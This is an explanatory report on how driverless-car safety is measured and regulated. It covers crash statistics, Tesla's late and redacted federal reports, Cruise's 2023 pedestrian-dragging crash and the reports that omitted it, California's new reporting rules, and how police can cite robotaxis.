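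Waymo's own estimate of the reduction is larger than the institute's. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The two results are compatible, because the institute counted any crash worth reporting to the police. Serious crashes matter more, but they are rarer, so estimates of how often they happen are less precise.

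Suppose that human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet had two, a rate 95% lower. Chance could easily have made the fleet's count one or five, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 99% lower. With ten times as many miles, and 20 crashes instead of an expected 400, the interval would narrow to between 92% and 97% lower. Deaths are even rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles on American roads, so the two deaths that companies had reported by June 2026 are weak evidence about whether driverless vehicles cause more or fewer deaths than human drivers.

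The institute's researchers read the narratives by hand, a method they describe as unsustainable now that the number of reports is growing so quickly. They call for better national data on both crashes and mileage.

### Borrowing methods from disease surveillance

Researchers who study incidents with other kinds of AI face a worse version of the same difficulty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) approaches it as health agencies approach an epidemic. An agency rarely knows how many people have a disease, only how many tested positive, which also depends on how many took a test and how long the results took. Similarly, reported AI incidents could rise because the systems have become more dangerous, because more people are using them, or because journalists have become more interested.

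The method estimates how many recent incidents have yet to appear in the records, divides the number of incidents by a measure of use, and adjusts for media attention where that distorts the count. Experts then use the results to place a type of harm in one of six phases, from no evidenced occurrence to rare and mitigated. In the rapid expansion phase, for example, incidents increase faster than use of the system does. If incidents and use both double, the harm has become more common, but each use is no more dangerous than before.

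Abraham and colleagues chose driverless vehicles as a test case because California requires collision reports and has records of autonomous miles. They took 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that depends on media coverage, and checked how well these reflected the mandatory reports. The sample included no incidents in 57% of the months, and the average delay in reporting was 170 days. By comparison, NHTSA's team counted just over 1,000 light-vehicle crashes between July 2021 and the end of 2024.

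With so few incidents, even a real drop in the rate per mile would be hard to tell from chance. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that infers hidden states of risk from noisy data. They gave it six states to match their six phases, because the data were too sparse to test whether six was the right number. They concluded that such a model can inform a panel of experts but can't replace it.

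In their second case, fraud and other harms from deepfakes, nobody records how much the technology is used. The researchers had to estimate it from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked popular deepfake software, assuming that the effect of each bookmark halved every two years. The estimate may follow the general trend in use, but bookmarks measure use much less directly than miles driven do.

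### Tesla's late and withheld reports

Tesla reports crashes of both its robotaxis and private cars using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 driver assistance systems. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 Level 2 crashes reported by Tesla, about 85% of the industry's reports. Lambert believes that Teslas have driven more miles with driver assistance than any other company's cars, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Tesla's high share of reports therefore doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous.

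Tesla submitted some reports several months or more after the crashes, although the rules at the time generally required them within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) records that the agency opened an audit on August 19, 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

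NHTSA followed up in September with a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), that lists more than 120 reports. Many of their serial numbers are consecutive, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches. For each report, the agency asked when Tesla first had notice of the crash and what caused the delay in reporting it. On some reports, the only source Tesla had listed was an internal review of its data.

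The date of notice determines whether Tesla missed the deadline. If a car's transmitter failed and the data never reached Tesla, the company may have reported on time once it found out. That would be much harder to argue if the data had been on its servers for months, since NHTSA's definition of notice covers information in any form. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks for a history of system outages and for details of faulty communication modules. The request excludes modules damaged in the crash, although a very violent crash may leave a car unable to transmit anything.

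NHTSA had also received allegations that Tesla never reported some crashes that customers had told the company about, and it asked Tesla for a list. Tesla had until November 6, 2025 to reply. NHTSA sent another version of the request on October 10. The audit still appears to be open more than a year later, and there is no sign that the agency has fined Tesla over the delays.

The order allows companies to claim that crash narratives are confidential. Lambert found that Tesla had blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Once a company properly files a claim, NHTSA keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request, so Tesla can keep a narrative from the public without first showing that it contains a trade secret.

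Lambert has tried to get around the redactions by matching reports to local news. The public fields still give the city, month, time, type of vehicle and road, and speed before the crash, so Lambert converts the time to local time and looks for a fatal crash that police recorded at that hour. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more crashes in November that an ongoing investigation had identified. This kind of work can show where a crash happened and who died, but not what the system did. It also can't show that the system was on at impact, because the order covers crashes in which it was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before.

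In May 2026, Tesla released the narratives of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported up to then. It had previously been the only company with an automated driving system to withhold every narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Most of the crashes were not the software's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* noted that a person had been driving the car remotely in at least two of them.

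By November, Motorhead had found five crashes in which a remote driver was controlling the vehicle. Tesla had marked its automated system as engaged in all five. In two of them, it had also left the remote driver out of the field for the vehicle's operator, so only the narrative showed that a human was steering. Without the narratives, a researcher would probably have counted those two as crashes that happened while the software was driving. The Insurance Institute's method would not work on a redacted report, because it depends on reading the narrative.

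### California's replacement for disengagement reports

California used a different measure for more than a decade. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing automated vehicles had to report every disengagement, which usually meant that the safety driver had taken over because of a technical failure or a safety concern. The last annual reports appeared in February 2026 and covered more than nine million test miles. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", so they are a poor basis for ranking companies by miles per disengagement.

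The number of disengagements a company reported depended heavily on when it told its safety drivers to take over. If two companies with identical software each tested for 100,000 miles, one might tell its drivers to take over whenever they felt unsure and report 50 disengagements, while the other might tell them to wait until a crash seemed likely and report five. The second company would look ten times better, even though it was taking more risks with the public. A company could also improve its figures by testing on quiet, familiar streets. The reporting requirement applied only to testing, so it did not cover commercial service under a deployment permit.

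The rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 ended these reports. Companies must now report the miles they drive. They must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, even if NHTSA drops its own requirement. The main gain is that both requirements now cover commercial service as well as testing, while the old rules required mileage and crash reports only for testing.

Companies must also report vehicles that get stuck in traffic, and system failures that require a test driver to take over. The second category keeps the most useful part of the old reports. It covers malfunctions that prevent the ADS from driving reliably, but not cases in which a driver took over only as a precaution.

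Hard braking is another new category. A company testing a vehicle must report any braking that stays above five metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least three metres per second (nearly seven miles an hour). Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, so a record of sudden braking could reveal a problem before it causes a crash.

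Simply counting these events would have some of the same faults as counting disengagements. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road is good driving, and a company shouldn't have a reason to make its cars brake less firmly. The DMV has partly dealt with this by requiring the report to give the type of object the vehicle detected, the location, and the change in speed. An official can then tell a car that stopped for a child from one that stopped for a plastic bag.

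The braking reports will still leave out a lot of city driving. They are required only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour, while the crashes NHTSA analyzed happened on roads with an average limit of 30. They are also required only during testing, so a company with a deployment permit doesn't have to report hard braking by its commercial robotaxis.

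## Cruise in October 2023: crash reports that omitted the dragging

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA within a day, as the federal order then required, but left the dragging out of its first two written reports. Three weeks after the crash, Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California.

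Most of what is known about the company's conduct comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the state's utilities commission (CPUC), along with an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, so its account depends on company records and what staff remembered.

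### The fleet cut of August 2023

The California DMV had already negotiated the voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet that August. InsideEVs reported that the DMV asked for the cut after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on. The DMV could not yet order a cut, but Cruise knew the agency could suspend its permits if the company refused.

Shrinking a fleet reduces its exposure but doesn't change how each car drives. The cut also gave Cruise a reason to seek a larger fleet again. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on October 3, the morning after the crash, to discuss expanding the fleet in San Francisco. Cruise therefore had to explain the worst accident in its history to the agency it was asking to approve the expansion.

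### Why the car drove on with a pedestrian underneath

At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver and an empty Cruise car set off side by side from a traffic light on Market Street. A woman crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

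Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a human driver probably would have hit her too. She landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, the last moment when a braking command could have prevented contact. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour. Its software had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian, but did not account for the possibility that they would collide and she would end up in the car's lane.

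The dragging had different causes. After the impact the car braked to a stop in just under two seconds. Its ADS was designed to respond to a collision according to what the car had hit and where. It calculated the point of impact from its last tracking data, but the woman was lying too low for the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, to detect most of her body. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the ADS registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the ADS was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

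The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the ADS did not recognize that it had reached a suitable place to stop. After less than a tenth of a second at rest, the car set off again and reached 7.7 miles an hour. The ADS briefly detected the woman's legs but did not track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the ADS treated as a malfunction. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the software could have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

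Exponent found no hardware fault. It also found that the software's trouble recognizing the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the collision system treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision between two cars, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. It is much riskier when the ADS is wrong about where the other party is. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

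### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Cruise staff reached the scene within 15 minutes. One contractor took more than 100 photos and videos, and saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual online channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. Remote assistance staff in Arizona may have known about the dragging earlier. In interview notes from more than a week later, one described seeing and hearing bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts.

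Cruise managers were mainly worried about the news coverage. The fire department's statement had not mentioned the Nissan, and early articles blamed Cruise. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. In exchange for a copy, the police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it. At 12:16 a.m., press staff drafted a line for reporters that said the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. This was false, but Quinn Emanuel found that the press staff did not know it yet.

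A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise was notified until the rest of the car's data had been uploaded at 6:28 a.m. By then the company's director of systems integrity had worked out what happened from remote assistance data. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in an online channel of 77 employees that the car had moved after the collision, and he confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been underneath. The dragging came up at a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting of more than 100 people and again when senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m.

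Cruise's senior leaders decided not to correct the company's public statement. One person recalled the reasoning that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. Until well into the afternoon, press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line and showing them a video that ended at the impact. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published the false account. On October 5, a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging from a local politician asked Cruise about it. Cruise did not answer, and Forbes published the allegation the next day, apparently the first public report of the dragging.

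### What Cruise told each agency

For its October 3 meetings with officials, Cruise planned to play the 45-second video without pointing out the dragging, and then answer questions.

When Cruise offered NHTSA a briefing that morning, the agency replied by email that it wanted to know how the car was controlled after the impact, and whether the ADS or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, one of Cruise's deputy general counsels called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it.

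The meeting with NHTSA began at 10:30 a.m. The engineer played the video from home, where his internet connection kept failing. He paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The officials did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody told them about the dragging. A Cruise lawyer at the meeting told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

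Accounts still differ on whether Cruise showed the full video at the DMV meeting, an hour after NHTSA's. Most of the Cruise staff who were there said the engineer had played all of it, with glitches. The DMV said the footage ended at the car's first stop, and one Cruise employee agreed that the full version had not played. A forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. At most, some recalled saying that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", the technical term for a safe, controlled stop.

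Three hours before the meeting, Cruise's senior vice president of government affairs had emailed the DMV's director a written summary of the crash, which also left out the dragging. The DMV did not get a fuller account from a formal crash report either, because Cruise filed only an insurance form. The state's crash form for automated vehicles included a narrative, but Cruise concluded that it applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was running under a deployment permit. The DMV asked for the full video on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed it a different recording that lacked the clearest camera angles of the second movement, then uploaded the right one after officials objected. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official said that Cruise had misled them, and a California Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

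Cruise briefed the CPUC by phone at about 12:30 p.m. on October 3. The employee who called used talking points that left out the dragging. He said he had offered to play the video, but the CPUC analyst stated under oath that the employee had not. Cruise said in a written answer to the CPUC on October 19 that the car had tried to pull out of its lane. The answer omitted the dragging, although the attached video showed it.

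Only the last meeting of October 3, at 3:30 p.m., went as planned. San Francisco transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions and had it replayed up to half a dozen times. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the video who said the dragging was easy to miss. But two Cruise employees who first saw the video at this meeting were startled when the car moved again, and one called the movement "very obvious".

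### The two written reports that left it out

A paralegal drafted Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA. He told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging at the time. He sent the draft for approval to the deputy general counsel who had raised the second movement that morning, and to the lawyer who knew the video had cut out. Cruise made small edits, such as changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but no one discussed adding the dragging. Cruise submitted the report at 2:37 p.m., an hour after the video. NHTSA's form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some Cruise staff said they thought they only had to describe the collision, but Quinn Emanuel rejected that interpretation.

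For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", and later explained that he meant only her medical condition. The report said there were no updates, and no lawyer checked it. Quinn Emanuel dates it October 10 and NHTSA dates it October 11. Forbes had published its article several days earlier.

Cruise described the second movement in a third report on November 3, after GM pressed for it. One of Cruise's lawyers had thought this unnecessary because the company was about to disclose the same fact in a recall report.

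NHTSA had already learned of the dragging from the video, so the first two reports did not conceal it from the agency for long. The omission still mattered because people who study crashes through the federal database rely on the written narratives. A narrative that left out the dragging would have made it look as if the Nissan's driver had caused the crash entirely.

### Whether Cruise meant to hide it

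Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and the mistaken belief that showing the video would be enough to disclose the dragging. It pointed out that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with the city. Showing the dragging to other agencies on the same day would have made little sense if Cruise was trying to conceal it from the DMV.

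This is a good argument against an organized cover-up, but it doesn't explain why nobody called NHTSA or the DMV afterwards to make sure they understood what had happened. By lunchtime, at least one lawyer knew that NHTSA had not seen the car move again. Engineers presented a detailed analysis of the movement to managers at 12:05 p.m. and to senior leaders at 12:40 p.m., and even then nobody called. Some employees also gave second-hand accounts of relief after the DMV meeting, including a remark that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasonably replied that this relief doesn't prove there had been a plan, but it does suggest that some people knew the DMV had missed something important.

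In November 2024, Cruise admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had found. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because Cruise had summarized Quinn Emanuel's finding as concerning the spoken briefings on October 3, while the criminal charge concerned the written report. A company may also accept a charge to avoid the risk of a trial. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't identify any employee who intended to mislead NHTSA.

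### The suspension, the recall and the fines

| Date | What happened | Legal ground | Amount or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | DMV suspended both driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles; misrepresented safety information; failure to disclose the second movement | No set length |
| November 2, 2023 | Cruise filed a recall | Federal vehicle defect law | 950 driving systems |
| 2024 | Settlement with the CPUC | Allegedly incomplete information and misleading public comments | $112,500 |
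| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA consent order | Alleged breach of the federal crash-reporting order | $1.5 million; two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement | False record intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000; three years |

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit (*Order of Suspension*, 2023) and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Newsday and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* both said the permits were "revoked", and the California State Assembly paper uses both "suspended" and "revoked". Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Before it could apply to have the permits back, it had to answer a list of questions from the DMV, including why it had not shared complete data at the start. The difference between suspension and revocation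 mattered little in practice, because Cruise never regained either permit.

The California DMV found that Cruise's cars were unsafe, and might have suspended the company even if it had explained everything on October 3. But the omission also counted against Cruise. In its order on the testing permit, the DMV said that Cruise had hindered the agency's ability to evaluate the vehicles' safety. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise disputed the DMV's account the same day and said it had shared the full video. The company had five days to challenge the suspension, according to the Times of San Diego.

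On October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, covering four incidents, two of which had appeared only on social media. Cruise's recall then dealt with the technical fault. In its filing, the company said its software update would have kept the car stationary on October 2, and it promised to install the update before resuming driverless service.

In its case against Cruise, the CPUC focused partly on an October 24 blog post in which the company said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000 and eventually settled for $112,500, which was still small for a company of its size.

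NHTSA imposed the largest fine, $1.5 million. The *Consent Order* does not explain how the agency arrived at that amount, but daily penalties would come to just over $1.5 million if each of the two incomplete reports counted as one violation for every day until November 3, at the current maximum of $27,874 a day. The settlement also covered any violations in the other crash reports that Cruise had filed before the consent order took effect in 2024. Cruise had reviewed those reports and added missing details to four of them.

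The consent order also required information that the standing order does not. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage and number of vehicles by zip code, important software updates, the benchmarks it used to judge safety, and known traffic violations, ticketed or not. NHTSA could have used the mileage to calculate the company's crash rates. But Cruise had no driverless service by the time these requirements began.

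Under the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise would avoid a trial if it paid the fine, cooperated, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year. If Cruise broke the agreement within three years, prosecutors could revive the charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office said it took into account the company's cooperation, its decision to publish the internal investigation, and the departure of the employees it held responsible.

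### Why losing the permits mattered more than the fines

The three fines came to about $2.1 million, or roughly $2,200 for each of the 950 driving systems in the recall. Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was far larger, at least $8 million according to one source cited in Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). If fines of this size had been the only risk of leaving an embarrassing fact out of a crash report, a company backed by GM could have treated them as a minor cost.

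The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in California the day it was announced. Within days, the company also paused driverless operations in its other markets, where the DMV had no authority. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Vogt and his co-founder resigned in November, and that Cruise announced 900 layoffs a month later, about a quarter of its workforce. NHTSA fined Cruise 11 months after the suspension, when the company had no robotaxi service running for the fine to deter. GM said in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that the service would not return.

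The suspension was one of several reasons the business ended. Regulators could have lifted it, as Pony.ai had regained its California permit after a crash in 2021, though with a safety driver. Cruise itself decided to pause operations nationwide, and GM chose to stop funding the company. Still, none of the fines put as much pressure on Cruise as the suspension did.

The criminal case may influence other companies more than the size of the fine suggests. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video before it filed its first report, but prosecutors still based a criminal charge on that report's omission of the dragging. A company that sends a regulator its raw data therefore can't assume it can leave the worst part out of its written account.

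The DMV said in its suspension order that it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, not from Cruise. It could not have acted on the omission without that information.

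## The San Bruno traffic stop and the problem of ticketing a car without a driver

In the early hours of Saturday, September 27, 2025, police in San Bruno, a small city south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driver's seat and, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025), no passenger. The officers didn't write a ticket. The department explained on social media that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Newsday, 2025).

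The officers contacted Waymo about what they called a glitch, and said they hoped reprogramming would prevent more illegal turns. A Waymo spokesperson said the company was looking into the incident. Because there was no crash, Waymo did not have to report the incident to NHTSA, and the police did not yet have a formal way to report a driverless car's moving violation to the California DMV. The U-turn became widely known only because officers happened to be watching that junction and their department posted photos of the stop. More than 500 people commented on the department's Facebook post, many of them angry that police had not ticketed the company.

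### Why the officers had nobody to cite

San Bruno police sergeant Scott Smithmatungol said that officers can ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. California's Vehicle Code mostly supports this. Section 22100.5 forbids a "driver" to make a U-turn at a traffic light except under certain conditions, and section 305 defines a driver as a person who drives a vehicle or has actual physical control of it. The ticketing procedure is also designed for a human being. Under sections 40500 and 40504, the officer writes down the person's name and address, and the person signs a promise to appear in court.

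Ticketing the driver makes sense because, as Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* points out, the ticket then goes to the person who committed the violation rather than to an owner who wasn't behind the wheel. Protecting the owner has little purpose when the company that owns the car also supplies the driving.

An officer could have read the code as allowing a ticket to Waymo itself. Under California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles, if nobody is in the driver's seat, the "operator" is the person who causes the technology to engage. The code elsewhere defines "person" to include a corporation, so Waymo could count as the operator. But the U-turn rule applies to drivers, and the DMV took the narrower view. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said that "existing citations must be issued to a licensed person", according to a Los Angeles Times article that also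 appeared in the Miami Herald as *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Waymo has permits to run a fleet but no driver's licence on which the DMV could record points.

### How six other states decide who the driver is

Several other states had dealt with this question years earlier, at least on paper.

| State | Legal source | Who counts as the driver or operator |
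|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Revised Statutes § 28-9702 (2021) | Police may cite the company running the vehicle, which must acknowledge this in writing beforehand |
| Texas | Transportation Code § 545.453 (2017) | The owner of the ADS |
| Georgia | Official Code § 40-1-1 (2017) | Whoever causes the vehicle to travel with its ADS engaged |
| Florida | Statutes § 316.85 (2019) | The ADS |
| Nevada | Administrative Code, chapter 482A (2012) | Whoever engages the autonomous mode, even from outside the vehicle |
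| Tennessee | Code, title 55, chapter 30 (2017) | The ADS, if its user follows the manufacturer's instructions |

Texas has one of the clearest answers, because a company can own an ADS, receive a citation and pay it. In Florida and Tennessee, the software is the legal driver. That helps establish that a car with an empty driver's seat can lawfully be on the road, but software can't pay a fine, so a court would still have to decide whether the company must pay for a red-light violation. The rules in Georgia and Nevada are ambiguous in another way, because a passenger who taps a button to start a ride arguably causes the car to move, although it is hard to imagine a court fining the passenger for a turn the software made.

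Police may not ticket a driverless car even when the law allows it. In June 2024, a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had driven into an oncoming lane near roadworks, spoke to a company employee through the car, and let it go without a citation, although Arizona's rules allowed one. Austin's school district has cited Waymo for passing stopped school buses, using cameras on the buses rather than traffic stops. There appears to be no public count of the citations police have issued to driverless cars for moving violations in any of the six states, so it is unclear how much difference these laws have made in practice.

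### Whether parking tickets changed Waymo's behaviour

A city can enforce parking rules without finding a driver. An officer leaves the ticket on the vehicle, and the city can collect from the registered owner. San Francisco has ticketed Waymo this way thousands of times, so the city's parking records are the best available evidence of how a robotaxi company responds to small, regular fines.

Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to city data obtained by Gazetteer SF for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. In 2024, when Waymo had about 300 cars in the city, it received 589 tickets, according to heise online's *Waymo*.

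Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) linked the increase to the fleet's rapid growth, but by a rough calculation, that growth explains only part of it.

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Approximate fleet | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | 300 | 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | 800 | 5 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | 145 | 1,200 | 6 |

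The fleet roughly quadrupled, while the weekly number of tickets rose about thirteenfold. The fleet figures for 2025 and 2026 cover the whole Bay Area and come from late summer, when the fleet was probably larger than its average for the period, so the number of tickets per car in San Francisco may have risen even more. Some of the rise could be because each car made more trips a day or the city sent out more parking officers, but there is no sign in the figures that the fines made Waymo park more carefully.

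The cost helps to explain why. In the first half of 2026, the fines came to about $14 per car per week. A company could easily decide to pay that instead of making passengers walk to a legal stopping place. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it pays through a city programme for fleets and is working to improve its parking.

Three locations also account for 15% of all the tickets. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) lists 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, near the tourist attractions of Pier 39, another 369 two blocks away, and 288 on Drumm Street in the financial district. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the most common violation in the city, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses.

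Herger, who is sympathetic to robotaxis, argues that these cars are usually stopping for passengers rather than parking, and that San Francisco has so little free kerb space that they often can't find a legal spot close enough. He blames the city for giving so much of the kerb to private cars. This is a fair defence of many of the ticketed stops, since human taxi drivers face the same choice. It is less convincing for an address where Waymo has received 577 tickets, because the company controls where its cars pick people up and could rule out that stretch of kerb or ask the city for a loading zone.

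Austin also tickets the vehicle. By mid-July 2026, Waymo had received 83 parking tickets there, totaling $9,325, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. Sixty-four were for stopping in tow-away zones. The largest single fine, $519, was for using a space reserved for disabled drivers. Waymo said it did not expect to be treated differently from other owners, and had paid all but $1,892.

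The tickets have been more useful as information than as punishment. San Francisco's parking officers recorded the type and location of each violation without the company's help, and a local news site could then obtain the data. The public has no comparable record of illegal turns or red-light violations by driverless cars.

### How a notice of noncompliance works

When San Bruno police stopped the Waymo, California had already passed a law to deal with the problem. Philip Ting, then a San Francisco Assembly member, wrote Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024. The bill created the notice of noncompliance and required companies to run an emergency hotline and keep their cars out of areas that officials close off. But under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the provision on notices could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations, which it did only in April 2026.

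Officers could first issue notices on July 1, 2026, the date given in the California DMV's regulation and in its memo to companies, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The California State Assembly paper gives January 1, 2026, but officers had no power to issue notices before the regulation provided for them.

The process begins when an officer sees what looks like a violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. A video from a passer-by isn't enough by itself, since the regulation refers to an officer who "observes" the violation. At a minimum, the officer must record:

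- the alleged violation;
- the date, time and location;
- the vehicle's licence plate number;
- confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged.

Confirming that a car was in autonomous mode can be difficult. An officer who stops the car can ask the company's remote staff, and each company must give first responders instructions for telling whether a vehicle is in autonomous mode. An officer who only sees the car go past has less information. This could matter for a company that sometimes uses remote drivers, because a car controlled by a remote driver looks as empty as one driving itself.

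The full form, OL 325, covers more than the minimum. Companies send its contents to the DMV in a spreadsheet, California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Template* (2025), which has columns for the vehicle's make, model and identification number, any person in the vehicle, and the name and company of anyone the officer dealt with. The officer also describes the driving behaviour and notes whether someone parked the car, towed it or drove it away. The location is recorded as GPS coordinates to four decimal places, precise to about 11 metres.

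The procedure depends on whether the officer stopped the car. In a traffic stop, the officer must give their name and department and explain the reason for the stop, as they would to a human driver. They then leave the notice in the car with its registration and insurance papers, or hand it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company must send the information to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving the notice. If the officer doesn't make a stop, they have 72 hours from the incident to send copies to the company and the DMV.

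An officer can mark a notice for priority review if the car's driving presented a clear or potential danger of injury to others. The company then has 24 hours instead of 72. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if it misses either deadline.

It isn't always obvious when the deadline starts to run. The statute sets it at 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice, but lets the DMV choose a different period. The DMV chose to count from receipt, and a notice in the glove compartment of an empty car might go unread for some time. This is a realistic concern, since Maxwell reported that in November 2026 a Waymo was seen driving through San Francisco with a parking ticket still stuck to its windshield. A company should know that police have stopped one of its cars,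 because its remote staff may well have spoken to the officer, but the rule would be clearer if the deadline ran from the stop.

Once the DMV has the notice, it can ask for more data, which the company doesn't otherwise have to provide. According to the Assembly's paper, this includes video recorded as the stop began, the car's speed and acceleration, the braking and steering commands, and plots of the car's distance from whatever was in its path and their relative speed. These records could show, for example, whether the ADS failed to detect a no-U-turn sign or detected it and turned anyway.

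If the San Bruno stop happened today, the officers could speak to a Waymo employee through the car, record the illegal U-turn on a form and leave the form behind. Waymo would have to report it to the DMV within three days. The DMV could request the video and investigate, but Waymo still wouldn't have to pay anything.

### No fine and no fixed consequence

News stories often call the notice a ticket, as in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, and the California DMV has said the new rules let police "cite" companies. The comparison is misleading because a notice doesn't carry a fine, and a company doesn't lose its permit after a set number of them. By law, a notice doesn't create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened.

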